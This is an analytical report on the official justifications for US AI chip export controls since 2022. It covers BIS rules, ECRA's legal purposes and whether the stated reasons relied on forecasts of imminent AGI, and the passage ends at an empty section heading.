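# AGI Timelines in the Official Case for US AI Chip Export Controls

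## What are the AI chip export controls, and what would count as a timeline argument for them?

The AI chip export controls are US regulations on foreign sales of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls, which applied to China, in October 2022. It has since widened them, tightened them and, for some chips, relaxed them. Its most far-reaching rule was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the "diffusion rule"), issued in January 2025. The rule set a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and introduced the first control on model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that let anyone who has them run it. BIS never enforced the diffusion rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

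AI improved very fast over those four years, and more people came to expect machines as capable as humans within a decade. The text of a control does not show whether officials acted on that expectation, because a government could adopt the same licence requirement out of fear of a rival's missiles or out of a belief that AI would soon transform the world economy. The reasons officials gave are better evidence, though they need to be sorted.

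### How a chip control works

Most export controls are licence requirements, not bans. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a code, a technical description and the destinations that require a licence. The list is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). In October 2022, BIS added entry 3A090 for high-performance chips and entry 4A090 for computers and assemblies that contain them (BIS, 2022). From then on, a company needed a licence to ship these items to China, send them on there from a third country, or transfer them between parties inside China.

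Since October 2023, the main measure of a chip under the controls has been its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000.

Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it, while case-by-case review has no default outcome. In 2022 BIS applied the presumption to most applications for the newly listed chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) switched to case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, made by the American chip designer Nvidia, falls within those limits. BIS expected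 the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, since a presumption of denial discourages companies from applying.

Some controls depend on the buyer rather than the item. The Entity List names particular companies and institutions, and a supplier needs a licence to send them controlled goods. The October 2022 rule tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations that BIS had listed between 2015 and 2021. BIS later extended such controls to the affiliates of listed firms, then suspended that extension for a year with its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

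Manufacturers outside the United States make many of the chips in question, so controls that covered only exports from US soil would have limited reach. Foreign direct product rules extend US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. Each rule covers only a specific combination of items, destinations, buyers or uses, as BIS explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). For example, a foundry in Taiwan that makes a controlled AI chip on American equipment needs a US licence to send it to China, even though the chip never passes through the United States. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set checking procedures for foundries and for the firms that package and test chips.

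### Why large AI models need so many chips

Developers train a large AI model by repeatedly adjusting its weights using an enormous body of text, images or other data. The total arithmetic this takes, called compute, is far more than any single machine can do. As an indication of scale, the diffusion rule covered the unpublished weights of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy*.

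Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to perform 10^26 operations. Fifty thousand chips sharing the work perfectly would need about two months. In practice they would take longer, because they have to exchange results constantly and fetch data from memory fast enough to avoid sitting idle. That is why the controls also cover high-bandwidth memory, a component that sits beside the processor.

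Weaker chips can do the same calculations, but a developer needs more of them, more electricity and more time. Chip controls therefore make a large model slower and more expensive to build, but not impossible. Developers can also rent chips from data centres over the internet, which BIS now limits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That limit equals about 570 chips at the ceiling of 21,000 TPP each.

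### Who decides

BIS publishes the rules and receives the licence applications, but it shares the review and decision with other departments, chiefly State, Defense and Energy. Commerce alone, however, is responsible for investigating violations of ECRA and the EAR, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress.

The White House can set the direction of a chip export rule before BIS writes it, so a rule issued by BIS may not reflect the agency's own reasoning. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia would be able to ship H200s to China, and the BIS rule followed more than five weeks later. The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that a 25 percent tariff took effect on the same day as the rule, and would presumably apply to the chips when they entered the United States for the laboratory tests that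 the rule requires. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff, had directed and written the November 2026 rule.

The main official record of the government's reasons for the chip controls is the preamble, the explanatory part of a published rule. BIS issued most of the chip rules as interim final rules, which take legal effect immediately and are opened to public comment afterwards. Their preambles therefore present the government's case as it stood before outsiders could formally respond.

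A rule can also be legally in effect without being enforced. The diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Companies were unsure which older requirements survived, and on 31 May 2026 BIS had to clarify one of them. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* summarises the guidance, under which exporters still needed a licence to supply the foreign branches of companies based in China, as they had since November 2023. BIS formally rescinded the rule only in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), eighteen months after announcing that it would.

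### The measures since October 2022

When BIS announced its second round of controls in October 2023, the press already expected updates at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS has since updated the controls more often than that.

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment for China | In force by stages, 7 to 21 October 2022 |
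| October 2023 | New chip thresholds, more equipment, more countries | Chip rule in force from 17 November 2023 |
| 2 December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment; new foreign direct product rules; more names on the Entity List | In force at once, with compliance on many points due by 31 December |
| 13 January 2025 | Diffusion rule: worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips; first control on model weights | Compliance due from 15 May 2025; never enforced |
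| 16 January 2025 | Checking procedures for chip foundries and packaging firms | BIS tightened them in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, by letter to the company and without a published rule | BIS began granting licences in August 2025 |
| 13 May 2025 | Announcement that BIS will rescind the diffusion rule | Formal rescission in November 2026 |
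| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces H200 sales to China | BIS rule followed in January |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to China and Macau | In force the same day |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on foreign branches of companies based in China | Confirms a requirement from November 2023 |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to such companies; licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil; formal end of the diffusion rule | In force the same day; comments open until 19 January 2027 |

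### Four kinds of argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or beats humans at almost any cognitive task. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy or on military power would be comparable to those of an industrial revolution. A system could be transformative without being AGI, for example if it radically changed warfare but was very bad at most human jobs. Definitions of AGI also vary, and some are much looser than this one, so a forecast that AGI is near means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

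Officials can defend a chip control without mentioning either. Most of the arguments they could make fall under one of four headings. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of argument | Claim | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Present-use argument | China already uses, or is seeking, the controlled items for weapons, intelligence or surveillance | "Chinese laboratories are designing warheads on these chips." |
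| Lead argument | The United States should stay as far ahead as possible in a technology, whatever it becomes | "We want our chips to be two generations better than theirs, always." |
| Capability-risk argument | More capable AI models will bring specific dangers, at no stated date | "A stronger model could talk an amateur through making a pathogen." |
| Timeline argument | Transformative AI is likely within a few years, so the control is needed now | "By 2028 AI will probably do the work of a whole weapons laboratory, so these chips must stop today." |

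Different evidence bears on each of these arguments. A present-use argument is much weaker if the Chinese laboratories turn out to use other chips. A lead argument hardly depends on AI and could be made in much the same way about jet engines. Someone who expects dangerous models only in the 2040s can sincerely make the capability-risk argument, though it is easy to mistake for a forecast of timing because it concerns the future. Real speeches mix the four, often in one paragraph.

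### Three tests for a timeline argument

A statement relies on short timelines if it names a level of AI capability, gives a date or pace for reaching it, and makes a case for the control that would fail if that date or pace were wrong.

The invented sentence about 2028 meets all the criteria. It names a capability (the work of a weapons laboratory) and a year, and it would give no reason to stop chip exports today if such AI were forty years away. The phrase "AI race" by itself meets none of them. It doesn't specify which capability the race is for or when anyone would reach it, which could be next year or in 2070.

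Official terms are a poor guide to capability, and have become a worse one since 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The November 2026 rule uses the new term throughout, but only as a new label for AI, not as a claim about machines far beyond human ability. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order takes over the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, so it would include a film recommender.

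An official can also cite a date without making a timeline argument. For example, China has announced that it intends to lead the world in AI by 2030, but an official who cites that goal isn't predicting what AI will be able to do by then. China could lead whether AI can do almost anything in 2030 or not much more than it can now.

The hardest question is whether the case for a control would fail without its timeline, because officials seldom say what would change their minds. One workable method is to remove the date and see whether the rest of the argument still supports the control. If it does, the date was at most a reason to act quickly. Some cases fall in between. Older military reasons might be enough to justify a control on China, while only a forecast of imminent transformative AI would justify extending it to the whole world. In that case, the argument depends on the forecast only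 for the extension.

Timelines matter to the case for chip controls because the controls work by delaying the target country. That country carries on with weaker, smuggled or rented chips while it invests in making its own. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security described China funding domestic makers of chipmaking equipment in response to the US restrictions. If transformative AI arrives during the delay, a handicap of a few years could matter enormously. If it arrives in 2050, the handicap may be long gone, and China may have a stronger chip industry than it would have built without the controls. A very near date also weakens the case, because a control adopted this month does little to stop a company from training a model next spring on chips it already has.

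### Stated, recalled and inferred reasons

It also matters who gave a reason and when. A stated reason is one that officials gave at the time, in a rule's preamble, a speech, a press briefing or testimony to Congress. Stated reasons are the best evidence of the official case but weaker evidence of what anyone believed. Several agencies and their lawyers edit a preamble, and they have a strong incentive to choose reasons that fit the statute. An official who privately expected AGI by 2027 might have seen no need to say so in the Federal Register, the government's journal of rules.

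A recalled reason is one given afterwards, typically by someone who has left office and can speak more freely. That freedom makes recalled reasons valuable, but a former official looking back from 2026 knows how fast AI went on to improve and can easily remember a vague worry as a firm forecast. Recollections are stronger evidence when a document or a colleague from the period supports them.

An inferred motive is an outsider's reading of why the rules exist. Morrison Foerster describes the rules since October 2022 as part of a larger geopolitical effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute for frontier AI. That may well be right, but it is the conclusion of lawyers advising clients, not a statement by BIS. A rule's design can partly support such a reading. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the diffusion rule's chip limits for some foreign data-centre companies would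 let them train models about twelve months behind the frontier. Whoever set those limits presumably thought a year's lead was worth having, but they could have thought so whether they expected AGI in 2027 or never.

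## What reasons does export control law allow officials to give?

ECRA, the statute behind the chip controls, lets officials justify them on a wide range of grounds. The military grounds are the oldest and most detailed, but a forecast about AI could fit under several grounds, and a court would probably never examine the forecast.

### The purposes Congress listed

Congress set out the purposes of export controls in a statement of policy, section 4811 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Under it, officials may use export controls only after fully considering the effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary. They may restrict items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, if that contribution would harm US national security. They may also restrict items when necessary to significantly advance US foreign policy or to meet international obligations.

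The military wording comes almost unchanged from the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, and Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) described ECRA as codifying long-standing BIS policy. Officials drafting a chip rule in 2022 could therefore use a familiar phrase. Section 4811 also lists more specific purposes, each of which suits some kinds of argument better than others.

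| Part of section 4811 | Purpose | Arguments it suits |
|---|---|---|
| (1)(A) | Keep items from adding significantly to another country's military potential | Present-use, capability-risk, timeline |
| (2)(A) | Control items for use in weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programmes or attacks on critical infrastructure | Present-use, capability-risk |
| (2)(B) | Preserve the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States | Lead, timeline |
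| (2)(D) | Carry out foreign policy, including the protection of human rights | Present-use, especially surveillance |
| (3) | Maintain US leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing | Lead |

The leadership clause is hard to use in support of a chip control, because Nvidia could quote it against the control as easily as BIS could quote it in favour. According to the clause, leadership depends on American companies being competitive in global markets, and officials must apply controls in a way that avoids harming it. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, a student note in a Berkeley law journal, goes further than the text by reading the clause as allowing controls whenever something threatens US market leadership. Section 4812 gives this reading some support, since it requires the president to maintain US technological leadership and to prohibit unauthorised transfers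 of technology. Fergusson and Kerr (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, an analysis for Congress, describe balancing security against export competitiveness as a decades-old problem, and ECRA leaves officials to strike that balance.

### Powers and procedure

Under section 4813 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce keeps the list of controlled items, requires licences, attaches conditions to them and creates exceptions. The Secretary may also take any other action necessary to carry out the law, unless another law prohibits it. Congress tied the listing of foreign persons on the Entity List to the purposes in section 4811(2)(A), which concern weapons, terrorism, military programmes and critical infrastructure. It did not do the same for the list of controlled items. If the law does lead officials to give military reasons, the effect should be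 stronger when BIS adds a Chinese company to the Entity List than when it controls a type of chip.

The Secretary can also tell a single company that it needs a licence, and a control that BIS imposes this way has no preamble. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), written about a June 2026 letter to the AI company Anthropic, notes that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters about semiconductor exports to China and does not publish them.

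The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments, and issue the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. A court can strike the rule down as arbitrary. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts BIS from nearly all of this. BIS can issue a chip rule without warning, and it doesn't have to write the preamble to withstand an ordinary lawsuit.

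The same section does require the president to notify two congressional committees of proposed amendments to the export regulations, with an explanation of their "intent and rationale", but it doesn't require anyone to publish that explanation. A historian of the chip controls might find those notices more useful than the preambles.

### The route for emerging technologies

ECRA has a separate process for emerging and foundational technologies. It is usually called section 1758, its number in the original act, though it is now section 4817 of the U.S. Code. An interagency group uses public and classified information to identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". It must consider how far other countries have developed each technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread.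 It must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. Commerce then sets the controls, which normally include at least a licence requirement for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The State Department proposes that other countries adopt the same controls. If the relevant international group has not adopted them within three years, the US agency may decide whether to continue them unilaterally.

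This is also the closest ECRA comes to requiring a technology forecast. Congress told an advisory committee to identify technologies that may be developed over 5 or 10 years. An official who believed that AGI was a few years away would have found this a natural place to argue it.

According to Cremean, BIS named AI under this process as one of 14 categories of emerging technology that it might control, and commenters objected that the categories were too broad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg later reported that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had criticized Commerce for asking for comments and then failing to follow through.

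In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule and took comments until December. Publishing the rule under section 1758 would have required a notice-and-comment period first. In the part of the preamble on chipmaking equipment, BIS explained that it was not using section 1758 because of an "urgent need" to counter China's actions.

BIS based its claim of urgency on China's "demonstrated intent and ability" to use the equipment for activities that worried the United States. That concern was about present uses and would be just as urgent if AGI were fifty years away, so the word "urgent" does not imply short timelines. A notice period would also have given Chinese buyers months to stockpile, which is a good reason to act quickly under any view of AI, although BIS did not mention it in that passage.

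### "Regional stability"

Every entry on the Commerce Control List carries one or more official reasons for control, which are much less detailed than the reasons in a rule's preamble. BIS placed the new chip entries mainly under "regional stability", a category that appears in its own regulations but not in section 4811. BIS used this category in 2022 for a control that the United States was imposing alone. It added that if an international export control group adopted controls on the same technology, those would replace the American one.

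The diffusion rule greatly broadened the regional stability category. AGORA's archive copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), shows that BIS placed the licence requirements for both chips and model weights in the regional stability section of its regulations. The same heading therefore covered chips bound for a Chinese supercomputer and unpublished model weights bound for almost anywhere, so it does not help distinguish one motive from another.

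### Which clause each preamble used

The preambles are more informative, though the clause BIS quotes can mislead. In October 2022 BIS cited ECRA's weapons provision to explain its new limits on Americans who help China make advanced chips. The provision covers American involvement with nuclear devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. BIS argued that military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian technology sector and its armed forces, made it hard to know which chips would end up in such programmes. It therefore required a licence even when the American involved could not tell whether the chips would be used in one.

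In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) linked the concerns behind that first rule to three of ECRA's purposes: countering military programmes that pose a threat, preventing weapons proliferation and protecting human rights. For its new control on high-bandwidth memory, it quoted ECRA's clauses on military potential and human rights. Just before those quotations, BIS argued that advanced AI models need this memory and that such models could enable military and intelligence applications, make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance.

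Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) listed the same four dangers in nearly the same words, this time crediting the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. But its preamble opened with the leadership clause (for which BIS cited the wrong title of the US Code), so the same capability-risk argument had now appeared alongside two quite different parts of the statute.

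The leadership clause also mattered less to the diffusion rule than its place in the opening suggests. BIS quoted it together with ECRA's requirement for predictable and adaptable rules, and concluded from the two that giving companies until May 2025 to comply would further US leadership. BIS made its case for controlling chips and weights afterwards, starting with what advanced models could do. The opening quotation therefore helps explain the compliance delay, but doesn't show that the controls rested on an argument about keeping a lead.

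### Would a forecast of AGI be a lawful reason?

Officials could probably cite the prospect of AGI if they connected it to military power or another of the listed purposes. Three of the law's clauses don't require a danger to be close or certain. The military clause covers items that *would* contribute to military *potential*, another covers military programmes that *could* threaten the United States, and a third calls for a system flexible enough to address new threats in the future.

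In December 2024, BIS based part of its legal case on China's goal of building a world-class military by 2049. If ECRA allows a control aimed at a military goal 25 years away, a forecast of transformative AI within five years is probably not too speculative.

A purely economic forecast would give officials a weaker legal case for export controls. Suppose an official argued that AGI would double China's growth rate and that the United States should prevent this. No clause in section 4811 makes a rival's prosperity a reason for control, so the official would have to show that the growth would strengthen China's armed forces, threaten US technological leadership or damage US foreign policy. An official could make a case for any of these, and the last is broad enough to cover many kinds of harm.

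### Would a court review it?

ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act removes the usual form of judicial review. A company can still contest a penalty, claim a violation of its constitutional rights, or argue that BIS has acted entirely outside its powers.

Cremean expects courts to keep deferring to the government, and the record supports her. Her main example is FedEx, which Commerce fined for carrying packages that contained restricted goods. FedEx argued that the regulations forced it to police an almost unlimited number of parcels. The trial court ruled that such economic burdens did not affect a fundamental right, and asked only whether the regulations were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. FedEx lost in that court and on appeal.

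There has been at least one other challenge to how the government has applied ECRA, although Cremean describes this as the only one. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company sought to suspend its placement on the Entity List, where BIS had put it over alleged forced labour. Congress did not include human rights among the purposes it set for that list. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing, citing the Secretary's catch-all power to take other necessary action. The court's test requires a challenger to show that an agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a clear and mandatory prohibition. The ruling was preliminary and did not concern AI, but it suggests that a control based on an AGI forecast could survive a court challenge even if the forecast fitted the listed purposes badly.

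The diffusion rule would have been a good test of these limits, but BIS never enforced it, so no exporter had a penalty to contest. ECRA's text gives some support to the argument that the rule went too far. Under section 4811, controls that the United States imposes alone should be limited to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests, which is hard to reconcile with a licence requirement for almost the whole world. The leadership clause requires officials to consider lost sales. The section's final paragraph also allows BIS to use its authority only to further *all* the objectives in the ten paragraphs before it. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every control, since one of those objectives is helping NATO forces work together.

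The control on model weights raised a separate legal question. ECRA does not reach exports that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects from regulation, including "informational materials", and it is unsettled whether model weights qualify. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that a plaintiff challenging the Anthropic letter has made a similar argument about a model and its outputs. It also doubts that using a model online is an export.

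BIS could have pointed out that it named specific dangers, created licence exceptions, gave companies time to comply and cited the emergency powers act alongside ECRA as authority for the rule. Most of the limits in section 4811 are also phrased as guidance ("should be limited") rather than as the clear prohibition that a court would look for. Cremean thinks that AI controls should be narrow and that hardware controls bring limited benefits, yet she expects courts to uphold them. The diffusion rule was likewise probably open to serious objection as a use of ECRA but unlikely to have lost in court.

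BIS did face a legal problem when it tried to rescind the diffusion rule. GAO concluded in a decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) that the May 2025 press release announcing the rescission was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a separate law that requires agencies to report their rules to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that they still faced some risk while the diffusion rule remained formally in effect, because the government has five years to bring a case.

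### Does the law explain the military language?

The law only partly explains why officials emphasized military reasons. The military-potential clause is old and familiar, and lawyers like to reuse wording that has worked before. Congress also tied the Entity List to military and security threats. But ECRA did not require officials to give only military reasons for the chip controls. Other clauses were available, courts were unlikely to scrutinize the officials' reasons, and the diffusion rule discussed the capabilities of AI models at length.

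Officials who prefer military language can still give dates. An official who expected AGI by 2027 could have written that advanced chips would transform China's military potential within five years, which would be a timeline argument that fits the oldest clause in the statute. If a preamble contains nothing like it, there must be another reason. Perhaps the drafters didn't believe it, the departments that had to agree on the text didn't all believe it, or someone thought it unwise to publish a forecast that could look foolish in three years.

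The lack of a forecast in a preamble is therefore weak evidence that nobody held one. Among the reasons that do appear, new arguments deserve more weight than repeated ones. BIS can copy a paragraph on military modernisation from one rule to the next with little thought, but somebody has to propose a new argument and persuade the other departments to accept it.

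## How did officials justify the October 2022 controls?

BIS justified the October 2022 rule almost entirely by what China's armed forces and police were already doing with advanced computing. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had made a broader case in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) for the largest possible American lead in a few key technologies. Neither BIS nor Sullivan made an argument based on when AGI might arrive.

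### The August letters to Nvidia and AMD

The controls began with private letters to two chip designers, Nvidia and AMD. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export its A100 chip, and the forthcoming H100, to China or Russia, according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips, according to a filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* that AMD had to stop sending its MI250 to China but could still sell the older MI100 there.

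Nvidia reported that the reason was the risk that the chips would go to a "military end use" or "military end user" in China or Russia. BIS did not publish the letter, so this is the company's summary. The wording also follows from the power BIS was using, section 744.21 of the EAR. Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022) explains that this section lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company if there is an unacceptable risk of military use or diversion in China, Russia or four other countries. An official with some other purpose would still have had to cite a military risk.

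In a slightly broader justification quoted by McGregor, a Commerce spokesperson told the press that China was using American technology, through military-civil fusion, to modernise its armed forces and abuse human rights. Both arguments concern how the technology was being used at the time. Including Russia also fits them, because Russia was at war in Ukraine and was not a serious contender to build the most advanced AI.

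Five weeks later, Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, said more about the letters at an event transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). He said the restrictions combined computing power with interconnect speed because buyers link these chips together in large numbers. He worried about how some countries might be using them in modelling, large language models and weapons development. At least one senior official therefore had language models in mind two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most of the public hadn't heard of them. But he mentioned them only in passing and didn't predict how they would develop.

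The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) soon mentioned AI as well when describing the letters. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the BIS press release that launched the October rule, described the chips as "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications". This is compatible with the military reason, since it concerns what the chips can do rather than who might obtain them.

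### Sullivan's speech of 16 September

Sullivan was speaking at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technology competition with China. He expected computing, biotechnology and clean energy technologies to be especially important "over the coming decade". Computing included microelectronics, quantum information systems and AI. He argued that better hardware, algorithms and datasets were leading to discoveries in virtually every scientific field, creating economic growth and driving military modernisation.

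Sullivan called all three families of technology "force multipliers", meaning that progress in them speeds up progress in other technologies. This is a large claim about computing, but it doesn't single out AI, since he grouped AI with chips and quantum computers and also applied the label to clean energy.

Sullivan's passage on export controls does not mention AI. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. As American technology advanced, officials could allow exports of older generations and keep the gap about the same. Sullivan said this approach no longer suited the strategic environment. Because some technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, are foundational, he said, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

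Sullivan's argument was almost entirely about keeping a lead over China. He justified that lead by the importance of the technology, and did not say what China would do with better chips or what the chips would eventually make possible.

He also cited the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to put dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could not only keep technology from adversaries but also harm them and, over time, weaken their forces on the battlefield.

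In the remarks published by Brookings, Chhabra added a practical test for choosing what to control. A control makes little sense if the target can copy the technology overnight or if a firm in another country takes over the sale. It makes more sense for chipmaking machines, which are extremely hard to replicate. The test measures US leverage over a technology rather than the technology's danger, and its result would be the same under any forecast about AI.

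### The claims in the preamble

When the rule came out on 7 October, its preamble was much more specific about China's conduct. The Bureau of Industry and Security began by saying that advanced chips and supercomputers improve data processing and analysis, including through AI. It added that China was rapidly developing exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations a second, and had announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. China's 2030 target is the only date in the preamble attached to AI.

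BIS then listed what China was doing with these systems, in the present tense throughout:

- **Command.** China was making its military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate.
- **Autonomous military systems.** BIS mentioned systems for radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which software learns to recognise and counter enemy signals.
- **Weapons design.** China was improving the calculations it used to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other advanced missiles, and to analyse battlefield effects.
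- **Surveillance.** China was using AI tools to monitor and track its citizens without regard for their basic rights.

All of these arguments concern present uses, but the evidence behind them is uneven. BIS was most concrete about weapons design. It said that China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors in the supercomputers TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, which US officials believed had a role in nuclear explosive activities. However, that finding dated from 2015, and the university had needed licences ever since. BIS named no system or military unit to support its claims about command and autonomous systems. It also gave no details about surveillance, although the 28 organisations whose restrictions it tightened included the facial-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

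Evidence of this kind could justify stricter controls on particular laboratories and companies, but to justify a licence requirement for every buyer in China, BIS also needed to invoke China's policy of military-civil fusion. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, did so in remarks to an industry advisory committee on 2 November (*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2022). She said the rule applied to all Chinese entities above its thresholds, whether or not BIS had listed them, because of that policy and because any use of the technology might pose a threat. Someone who thinks American officials can usually tell a Chinese cloud company from a weapons laboratory could accept every claim on BIS's list and still find the rule too broad.

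The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls on chipmaking equipment more by what China might do in future. It said that China was already developing and producing advanced chips for weapons, and that it would harm US interests if China could make the most advanced ones itself. One example was the gate-all-around transistor, a newer design. BIS described it as allowing 50 percent faster operation and as inherently resistant to radiation, which would help with military satellites. Faster chips would also do the heavy computing needed to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles.

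BIS supported this part of its case by quoting the US intelligence community's April 2021 threat assessment, which forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. So the drafters were willing to include a prediction with a timescale when an official one was available. They may have had no comparable official estimate for AI.

In its statement of purpose, BIS came closest to treating AI progress itself as the problem. It wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or "further develop AI and 'supercomputer' capabilities", but only for uses contrary to American interests.

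### The thresholds and the reasons they fit

A chip needed a licence under the new entry, 3A090, only if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing-power score of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as the later TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave 600 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or 300 trillion sixteen-bit ones, as examples of performance that would reach this score. The second was the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with chips other than memory.

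Nvidia's A100 performs up to 312 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. The limits were therefore equal to or just below the A100's figures, much like those in the August letter. The entry would not have covered an equally powerful chip with links of 500 gigabytes a second.

The score uses whichever bit length gives the highest result. Developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while simulations of physical events such as a nuclear explosion usually need 64 bits. The A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 1,248, below the threshold. The control covered the chip because of its speed at the shorter bit lengths that AI uses, so the threshold fits BIS's claims about command, autonomous systems and surveillance better than its claim about weapons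 design.

The separate control on supercomputers fits the weapons-design justification much better, because BIS defined a supercomputer partly by its 64-bit performance. An exporter needed a licence even for many weaker chips if it knew they would go into such a machine in China.

| Control | Threshold | Stated reason it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Score of 4,800 or more, and links of 600 gigabytes a second or more | AI for command, autonomous systems and surveillance |
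| Supercomputers | 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet | Design of nuclear weapons and missiles |
| Plants making logic chips | 16/14-nanometre process or finer, or non-planar transistors | Chips for weapons, supercomputers and AI |
| Plants making DRAM, a computer's working memory | 18-nanometre half-pitch or less | Sullivan's lead argument |
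| Plants making NAND, the flash memory used for storage | 128 layers or more | Sullivan's lead argument |
| Deposition tools, which lay down very thin films of material on a chip | Eleven technical descriptions | Stopping China from making advanced chips itself |

The limits on chip plants had the widest reach. Exporters needed a licence for any item covered by the EAR, however ordinary, if they knew it would help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant beyond those limits. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licences for Chinese-owned plants and promised case-by-case review for plants owned by companies from the United States and certain partner countries. It also restricted supplies to Chinese firms trying to build their own chipmaking tools.

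The memory limits fit the preamble least well. BIS asserted that advanced memory has more significant military and intelligence uses, and mentioned its greater storage capacity. It didn't explain why 128-layer flash memory, which ordinary phones and laptops also use, was particularly dangerous in weapons. Sullivan had named memory alongside logic as a foundational technology, so his argument covers these limits more easily than BIS's does.

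### What Commerce officials said at the launch

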